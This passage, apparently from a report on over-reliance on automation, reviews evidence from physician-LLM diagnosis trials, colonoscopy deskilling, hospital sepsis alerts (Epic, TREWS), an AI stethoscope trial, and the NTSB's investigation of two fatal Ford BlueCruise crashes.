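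Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also received a nudge, a small change in presentation meant to influence behaviour without restricting choice. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the output of three LLMs from different model families.

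Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the loss that wrong advice caused in the earlier Pakistani trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and are not directly comparable. The nudge's number and coloured light also take far less time to read than an explanation, so it looks like the most promising of the four remedies.

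The physicians received both parts together, so the comparison cannot show which one helped. The heart-sound experiment suggests it was the case-by-case signal, because a general statement of 96% accuracy did not protect participants there and may have made them more trusting.

The bigger uncertainty is whether the traffic light would work on errors that the models make on their own. The researchers planted the mistakes in ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three models were unlikely to make the same ones. In ordinary use, several models may get a difficult case wrong in the same way. The light would then be green when the doctor most needed a warning, and the agreement between models would make the wrong answer look more credible.

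### What good advice adds

Any remedy that makes doctors more sceptical also does harm if they start to reject correct advice. Good advice can be very valuable, as the MASAI trial showed for mammography. Sánchez reports similar results for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a trial with 685 patients, software that marks suspicious areas on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

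Advice on open-ended diagnosis has a more mixed record. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through up to six complex written cases each. Those who could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians gained almost nothing from a tool that outperformed them, which is a case of disuse. They didn't save much time either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives averages of 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without, which is also not a significant difference.

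Sánchez suggests that the contrast may arise because a doctor can check a mark on an image by looking at the spot, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why doctors find it hard to tell when to follow a more accurate adviser.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured both the benefits and the harm of AI advice. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by an LLM. In 140 of them, a separate AI system listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to carry out. The doctor could use or ignore these suggestions before submitting up to three diagnoses.

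With the assistant, the correct diagnosis was among those three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it (a gain of 12.3 points, 95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The correct diagnosis came first in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer.

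The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see it, and in 29 of these (57%) the doctor's first diagnosis matched it. The assistant also ran in the background of the unassisted consultations, where doctors could not see its suggestions. It was wrong in 47 of those, and in 19 (40%) the doctor made the same mistake, since some cases mislead both people and software. The difference between the groups, about 17 percentage points, is therefore a better estimate of the harm from seeing wrong advice than the 57%, though with so few cases it could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

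The benefit also depended on the difficulty of the case. Accuracy was 43.9 points higher with the assistant in the hardest quarter of cases, but 7.7 points lower in the easiest quarter. The researchers measured difficulty by how often unassisted doctors had failed. Each case had only about three unassisted consultations, so some will have looked hard by chance. This exaggerates the pattern, but the direction is plausible, because a doctor who already knows the answer has little to gain from seeing alternatives.

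The overall gain may be smaller in real practice because the researchers chose unusually difficult cases and barred the doctors from looking anything up, which doctors can normally do. The authors list Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among their affiliations.

### Deskilling

The experiments so far lasted hours at most. Over months or years, doctors who work with good software might also get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

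The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the clinics introduced the software with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction so that doctors had time to get used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had spent an average of 27.6 years in the profession.

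Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4%. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) means that doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

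The main objection is that the study was observational. It didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and it had no comparison group of clinics without the software, so any other change that winter could have caused the drop. Patients seen after the introduction were slightly younger and more likely to be male. Budzyń and colleagues still found a clear decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for the examination.

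The doctors were also busier after the introduction of AI. The study includes 1,382 colonoscopies from after the introduction, counting those done with AI, and 795 from a period of similar length before it. Doctors who have to work faster may miss more adenomas, whether or not they have used AI.

Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have fallen into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something, rather than lost their skill. Three months is probably too short a time to lose an ability practised for decades. In a letter to the journal about the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when AI was assisting them. A habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but it is just as dangerous for a patient examined when the software is off.

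Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter, argue that doctors may simply shift their effort to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part. They think this becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is unavailable or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

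They also pointed out that a decline in doctors' unaided performance could inflate the benefit reported in trials that favour AI, because in many of these the same doctors examine patients with and without the software. Suppose doctors used to find adenomas in 28% of patients, working with AI lowers their unaided rate to 22%, and the software brings it back up to 28%. The trial would report a benefit of six percentage points, although patients would be no better off than before the software was introduced.

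However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes Okumura and colleagues' study of AI-assisted colonoscopy as "a reassuring signal". Doctors might learn from the software's marks what they tend to overlook, though this may depend on how they use the software.

Hospitals can take precautions before researchers settle the question. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend separately measuring doctors' performance with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the system switched off. Bainbridge recommended much the same for plant operators.

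## Sepsis alerts and an AI stethoscope that clinicians did not always use

AI advice can help or mislead doctors only if they look at it. In everyday practice, clinicians have not always used hospital software that warns of sepsis or an AI stethoscope for general practitioners (GPs).

### How a sepsis alert works

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. At least 1.7 million adults in the United States develop it each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Antibiotics and fluids work best early, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses.

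Alert software looks for these signs in the patient's electronic record. It recalculates a risk score every 15 to 20 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has set, an alert appears. A nurse or doctor then has to notice it, examine the patient and decide whether to order tests and treatment. The software is decision support, so an alert does not help the patient unless someone responds to it.

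### The Epic Sepsis Model and its false alarms

Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

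One measure of such a model is how often it scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83%, but the Michigan researchers found 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

*External validation shows Epic Sepsis Model is a poor predictor of sepsis* (Dai and Pratte, 2021) reports that the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, of which the model caught 843 and missed 1,709. Clinicians would have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis (6,971 ÷ 843 ≈ 8.3).

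An alert therefore added little information. The average patient had a 6.6% chance of sepsis. The chance was 12.1% for patients with an alert and still 5.4% for those without one.

Clinicians had also given most of the 843 patients timely antibiotics anyway. Epic defended the model in a reply to the study, quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, saying it would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That works out at 38 alerts for each such patient, or more than six hours of work if each check takes ten minutes.

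These figures include only one alert per stay, although a patient's score can pass the threshold many times. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports that clinicians who responded every time would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

If only one alert in eight were a real case, a nurse's first five alerts would all be false about half of the time. Nurses who learn from this will answer later alerts more slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. This is understandable, because every false alarm takes time away from another patient, but some of the ignored alerts are real. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as the model's errors.

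Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and that doctors and nurses on the ward should have a higher one. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of sepsis cases at the low one, and raising the threshold could only increase that share.

A deeper problem was that the model's developers had defined the start of sepsis as the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor was already worried. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. Its accuracy was 87% in the most favourable analysis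 but 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

### Epic's second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version ranked patients correctly 82 to 92% of the time, compared with 65 to 84% for the original. Its correct predictions of sepsis typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected it.

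The new version still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. Over a whole hospital stay, the figure was four to eight alerts per case.

Much of the difficulty is that sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the model wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis. But only about 18 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis that the model could have predicted. It would flag 11 of those 18 and about 40 of the other 982, so roughly four in five alerts would be false. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for eight hours, but Wong and colleagues point out that this reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate.

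By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

### How TREWS fitted into the work

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, had a much better reception. Clinicians at five hospitals recorded a judgement on 89% of its alerts, and on 73% within three hours. The table compares its results there with those of the original Epic model in Michigan.

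| | Epic model, Michigan | TREWS, five hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays or visits | 38,455 | 469,419 |
| With an alert | 6,971 (18%) | 31,591 (7%) |
| With sepsis | 2,552 (7%) | 9,805 (2%) |
| Sepsis cases with an alert | 843 (33%) | 8,033 (82%) |
| Patients flagged per sepsis case found | 8.3 | 3.9 |

The comparison is biased in favor of TREWS because its figures include alerts that appeared after a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, whereas the Michigan researchers excluded alerts that came after clinicians had intervened. The two studies also defined sepsis differently.

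The way TREWS presented its alerts probably helped too. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at one of the hospitals. Before TREWS, the hospital had used a simple rule that triggered a pop-up. One physician found the pop-up "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test, a blood test used in sepsis care, even after a doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

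TREWS instead placed an icon in the list of patients and let clinicians carry on working. Clicking the icon opened a page of the patient's measurements, with stars next to those that had contributed most to the alert. The doctor could confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrived, and could order treatment from the same page. Nurses had their own section for recording an assessment.

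After feedback from clinicians, the developers also made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it raised an alert. Alerts came somewhat later, but doctors at the bedside could then find something to check them against. Henry and colleagues argue that clinicians may reject predictions that come too early to verify, and lose trust in the system as a result.

None of the 20 clinicians fully understood how the software worked, but they came to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and reading how it had been tested. The developers attended staff meetings and changed the system in response to requests. Several clinicians still worried about over-reliance, and one had seen people stop assessing patients once a tool gave them instructions.

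Interviews with 20 users at one hospital cannot show which of these features mattered most. The authors' affiliations include Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS.

### Whether TREWS saved lives

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied sepsis patients at the five hospitals. After statistical adjustment, patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours were 18.7% less likely to die in hospital than the other patients with alerts.

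This does not prove that TREWS or the quick response saved them, because nobody assigned patients to receive a quick or slow response. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of confounding, which means other differences between the groups may explain the result. Clinicians may respond faster when a patient is clearly infected or the shift is well staffed, and either could improve survival even without an alert.

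Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct TREWS alert when the patient lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways, and during evening and night shifts. These patients might die more often no matter how quickly a clinician confirmed the alert. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences, and the records may not show how ill a patient looked or how busy the doctor was.

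The comparison also had no group of patients treated without TREWS. If a doctor already suspected sepsis and was about to treat it, confirming the alert may have reflected good care rather than caused it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Bayesian Health's commercial version in April 2026. This kind of clearance means a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and does not establish that the device reduces deaths. FDA (2026) specifies that clinicians should not rely solely on the software's "Sepsis Risk High" flag to decide whether a patient has sepsis.

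### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

The strongest evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from a much simpler system. In the SCREEN trial, led by Yaseen Arabi of King Abdulaziz Medical City in Riyadh, wards at five hospitals began showing staff electronic alerts at different times, in random order. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts.

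According to Critical Care Reviews, the alerts used qSOFA, a score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. SCREEN therefore supports giving staff a warning, but it doesn't show that machine learning improves the warning.

Most of the randomised evidence on machine learning concerns how quickly and correctly staff treat patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a single-centre trial in Thailand. With a machine-learning alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under usual care.

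Clinical Trials Arena reports another trial, in which AI reviewed patients' records and gave doctors feedback on how well they had followed a US standard for sepsis care. Care met the standard for 82.9% of patients in the AI group and 70.1% in the control group. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, but the trial had only 301 patients and could have missed a real difference.

### The TRICORDER trial of an AI stethoscope

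Clinicians can also fail to use a tool that they have to pick up before it produces any output. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, tested such a tool in UK general practice. The stethoscope records heart sounds and the heart's electrical activity for 15 seconds. Three algorithms then each give a yes-or-no result for one condition: weak pumping (a form of heart failure), atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) or heart valve disease.

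The researchers randomly assigned 205 practices, 96 to receive stethoscopes and training and 109 to continue as usual. The first group had about 702,000 registered patients and the second about 851,000. The first main outcome was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses among all registered patients, including those not examined with the device. The second was whether patients were diagnosed in the community or only after admission to hospital.

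After 12 months, the stethoscopes had made no detectable difference to either outcome. The rate of new heart failure diagnoses was 0.94 times that in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The result is compatible with a rise of at most about 2%.

GPs and their colleagues barely used the device. The 972 clinicians who tried it recorded 12,725 examinations, an average of 13 each. These covered at most 1.8% of the registered patients, so even a large benefit for the people examined could have gone undetected in the overall rate.

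### Higher detection among examined patients

Patients examined with the stethoscope had nearly twice as many new diagnoses of heart failure, and three times as many new diagnoses of irregular heart rhythms, as patients who were not (Medcalf, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*). Some coverage led with this finding, including Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026).

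Comparing patients examined with the stethoscope to those who were not cannot replace the main result, because TRICORDER randomly assigned stethoscopes to practices but let clinicians choose which patients to examine with them. Clinicians had good reason to pick patients with symptoms such as breathlessness, who are already more likely to have heart disease. If the patients they chose were twice as likely as others to have heart failure, a device that did nothing would appear to double detection.

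Kelshiker and colleagues report that use of the stethoscope was "independently associated" with higher detection, but statistical adjustment may not capture why a GP decided to examine a particular patient. The practices that kept using the device may also have been better at finding heart disease. A fairer test would examine similar patients with the stethoscope and hide a random half of the results from their doctors.

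The main result is the better guide for a health service deciding whether to hand out the stethoscopes in the same way. It does not show whether they would help if clinicians used them regularly.

### Why practices stopped using it

After 12 months, 70% of the practices with AI stethoscopes had stopped using them or used them infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*. Mihir Kelshiker, one of the trial's leaders, said the device added extra steps to routine care and was poorly integrated with electronic health records. TREWS, by contrast, ran inside the record system that hospital staff already had open.

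False alarms may also have discouraged use, although the reported reasons were about workflow. Two thirds of the people the stethoscope flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it, according to a blood test or heart scan. Its flags were still correct more often than most of the sepsis alerts, but each false alarm can cause anxiety and unnecessary tests. Clinicians also averaged only 13 examinations each, which gave them little opportunity to learn when to trust the device.

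## Two fatal crashes in hands-free Ford cars

In early 2024, two drivers using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people in total. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. These drivers appear to have relied on their system too much, unlike the GPs who left the AI stethoscope largely unused.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs both crashes largely from data the cars recorded. The NTSB is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It can recommend changes but cannot order them.

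### How BlueCruise divides the driving

BlueCruise is partial driving automation (SAE Level 2), which by definition cannot recognise or respond to every hazard. Unlike a driverless taxi, a car using BlueCruise needs a driver, who remains responsible and has to notice whatever the system misses and take over, often without a warning.

BlueCruise steers to keep the car in the centre of its lane and uses adaptive cruise control to hold a set speed and slow down behind slower traffic. It has two modes.

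| | Hands on the wheel | Hands-free |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Most roads with clear lane markings | Highways that Ford has approved |
| Top speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |
| How it checks the driver | Camera and force on the steering wheel | Camera |

The camera sits on the steering column and tracks the driver's eyes and head. Software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments or the centre screen, and counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windscreen. After five seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a visual alert, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops. The system cannot detect drowsiness or drunkenness.

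Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. At long range, sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind.

Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that can work at any speed above 3 mph, but it requires high confidence from the radar and camera together. Ford told investigators that it did not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

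On a highway at night, the driver was therefore the only dependable protection against a stopped car. Ford's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it doesn't mention the 65 mph limit. Drivers whose cars had always slowed for traffic ahead had little reason to suspect that they might not slow for a stopped car.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 p.m., a 44-year-old man was driving a Mustang Mach-E home to Houston on Interstate 10. BlueCruise was in hands-free mode, and the car was traveling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane. Investigators could not determine why it had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas legal limit.

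The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid it 5 to 15 seconds earlier. The Ford driver did nothing to avoid the Honda, whose driver died in the crash.

The Ford driver had been following directions to a charging station on the centre screen. The car twice alerted him to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The glances at the road totalled one second, and each was too short for him to recognise that the Honda wasn't moving. The software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

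The driver later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E through roadworks on Interstate 95. The car was in BlueCruise's hands-free mode, travelling at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A driver ahead of the Ford swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford then hit the Elantra and killed both men, one standing on the road and the other getting out of his car.

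The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Her blood also contained THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. The software recorded with high confidence that she was looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. But a picture from the driver-facing camera two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

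Unlike the car in San Antonio, this one also recorded what its forward sensors detected. The sensors detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact. The detection had a confidence level of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to respond.

The NTSB concluded that both drivers had enough time to identify the hazard and begin to avoid it. This is less certain for the Philadelphia crash, because the road curved over a slight crest and the Elantra was therefore in view for only about 160 metres, or five seconds at the Ford's speed. The car that swerved may have blocked the view for part of that time, and the recording is too short to show when it moved aside. The evidence better supports the board's argument that an attentive driver travelling at 45 mph would probably have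 had time to react.

### Why speed mattered so much

At 72.4 mph, a car covers about 162 metres in five seconds, slightly more than the distance from which the Elantra was visible. A driver who looked away just before the Elantra came into view would therefore hit it at about the time BlueCruise gave its first alert.

The table compares this with the same situation at the speed limit. It assumes that the driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes as hard as a dry road allows (a deceleration of 1 g). In a simulator study cited by the NTSB, drivers who had looked away from the road for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond.

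| | At 72.4 mph | At 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in five seconds | 162 m | 101 m |
| Distance to the Elantra at the first alert | None | 59 m |
| Distance needed to react and stop | 118 m | 61 m |
| Energy of the moving car (45 mph = 1) | 2.6 | 1 |

At 45 mph, even a driver who had looked away for the full five seconds would have slowed to about 13 mph before hitting the Elantra. The energy in the last row grows with the square of the speed: (72.4 ÷ 45)² ≈ 2.6.

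At the higher speed of 72.4 mph, an earlier alert would not have prevented the crash. After three seconds of looking away, the driver would have had 63 metres left and would have hit the Elantra before starting to brake.

BlueCruise allowed this speed because it doesn't require drivers to use Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, a separate Ford feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit. Drivers can set that feature to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The car did not record whether the feature was on, but the NTSB infers that it was off in Philadelphia, since it would have capped the speed at 65 mph. Hands-free mode also remains available in roadworks as long as the lanes stay wide enough.

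Drivers can also switch off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise is running. The drivers in both crashes had left it on, so the option did not contribute to either one. The NTSB still objects to the option because it removes a layer of protection when drivers may be paying less attention.

### What the driver camera missed

BlueCruise's five-second timer restarts whenever the system registers a look at the road, even one lasting 0.2 seconds. The San Antonio driver could therefore have kept glancing between the screen and the road indefinitely without another alert.

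Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates car safety, has a stricter test. Its top ratings require a warning after three seconds of continuous distraction, or after a total of 10 seconds of looking away within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB calculates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. The period must have been slightly longer than 30 seconds, because the first alert came 29 seconds before the crash, after he had looked away for at least five seconds. His glances at the road would have been too brief to reset Euro NCAP's count.

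Another warning might not have prevented the crash. The driver had just received two, and after each he kept his eyes on the road only briefly.

The problem in Philadelphia was that the software could not tell whether a driver was looking at a phone or at the road. Investigators tested this in a parked Mach-E with a driver of similar height to the woman, who held a phone where she seems to have held hers. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, the software correctly classified him as looking at the instruments. When he looked at the phone, held upright or sideways, the software classified him as looking through the windscreen. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot detect an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

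A test of one driver in a parked car can't measure how often the software makes this mistake, but it shows that a driver could use a phone this way without getting an alert.

Better eye tracking would not fully solve the problem, because it measures only where a driver is looking. The NTSB cites research in which drivers noticed a hazard, which is the first part of situation awareness, but wrongly predicted that the car would deal with it.

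### How far over-reliance explains the crashes

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes, and attributed their distraction to over-reliance on BlueCruise. The evidence for over-reliance is stronger in the San Antonio crash. That driver was sober, had owned the car for nearly 12,000 miles and knew the system, yet he kept looking at the navigation screen after two alerts. People driving without automation also look at navigation screens, but they have to keep looking up to steer.

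Alcohol alone could explain much of the driver's behaviour in the Philadelphia crash, since drunk drivers also speed and use phones in ordinary cars. The board infers over-reliance on BlueCruise from how she held the phone and from an earlier alert for looking away, but it could not interview her or establish how well she knew the system.

According to the NTSB, the cars' limitations also contributed to the crashes. The San Antonio car could not detect and respond to the Honda, and in the Philadelphia case Ford had not properly linked BlueCruise to its speed control. Both drivers had agreed to supervise the car, but Ford had designed a system that was weakest in rare events on otherwise easy roads, where people are most likely to stop paying attention.

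### Ford's defence and the board's recommendations

Ford told investigators that its software has to balance the risk of missing a stopped car against the risk of braking unnecessarily, and that its approach matches the rest of the industry's. The NTSB partly agreed, finding that both crashes were probably beyond what the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle. It also credited Ford with restricting hands-free driving to suitable highways and with using a camera to judge drivers' attention, which is better than relying only on the force on the steering wheel.

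In letters sent in April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford and two federal bodies to respond within 90 days. Its main recommendations were:

- Ford should make the camera system detect repeated short distractions and phones in the driver's line of sight, and give alerts sooner. It should also keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running and allow less speeding.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, should require similar driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. These cars should also record how the system was working before a crash and notify the manufacturer automatically.
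- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds that reflect what the whole system can handle.

"We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology," said the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, in a news release by the NTSB (2026).

The recommendation on automatic notification follows from how Ford learned of the crashes. It found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Manufacturers have to report serious crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, but only once they know about them. By the end of 2025, Ford had reported 35 incidents. Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the national total. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, so we can't tell from these counts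 which company's system is safer.

### What regulators have done

NHTSA opened an investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, listing four crashes and three deaths. Accardi reports in *NHTSA Orders Engineering Analysis Of Ford BlueCruise After Crashes* that the agency's initial findings suggested the system had difficulty detecting stationary vehicles. According to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes*, the analysis covers models from 2021 to 2024 and must come before any recall decision.

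A broader NHTSA rule on emergency braking requires most new cars from September 2029 to be able to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must activate, but the rule doesn't specify how much they must slow the car.

Even late braking could save lives. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking 146 feet (45 metres) away. Citing a study of US crashes, it puts the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76% in a 74 mph crash and below 1% in a 39 mph crash.

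Progress on driver monitoring and crash data has been slower. NHTSA is researching driver monitoring but has not set a standard. In 2025 it dropped a plan to consider requiring cars to record data on partial automation. It also missed Congress's November 2024 deadline for requiring technology that detects impaired drivers. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

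Ford is expanding BlueCruise. Drivers have covered one billion hands-free miles with it, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. The cars that crashed had version 1.0, and the latest is 1.4, but AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports the NTSB's finding that even the newest version would not have prevented the crashes. Levin's *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* describes a second generation that will handle motorway junctions and merging under the driver's supervision.

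### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Showing that BlueCruise makes driving safer would require a comparison with similar cars and drivers on the same roads without it, which a total of a billion miles does not provide.

The NTSB reports that Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, made this kind of comparison for older systems. She compared Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After adjusting for other differences, such as headlight quality, she found no reduction in crashes from partial automation. The institute regards partial automation as a convenience feature, but warnings and automatic emergency braking do reduce crashes.

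The Nissans were from 2017 to 2019 and the BMWs from 2013 to 2017, so the result may not apply to newer hands-free systems. The study also included cars with the feature regardless of how often their owners used it. If owners used it for only a small share of their driving, any benefit or harm could be too small to detect in the overall results.

Other IIHS research suggests why automation might not make driving safer overall. In a survey, owners of cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and believed this was safer than doing them while driving manually. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. In a four-week trial, drivers did such things considerably more with a newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with an older one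 from the same manufacturer.

This is an example of Bainbridge's irony, since a system that seldom needs help gives its supervisor less reason to watch. Letting the driver share the steering might help. The NTSB cites research in which shared steering made the car follow its lane less precisely but kept drivers more engaged. Shared steering works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so it cannot fix a hands-free system.

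### Federal inquiries into Tesla

Tesla sells two partially automated driving systems. Autopilot steers and controls speed, mainly on highways, while Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also handles junctions and city streets. Full Self-Driving still requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over.

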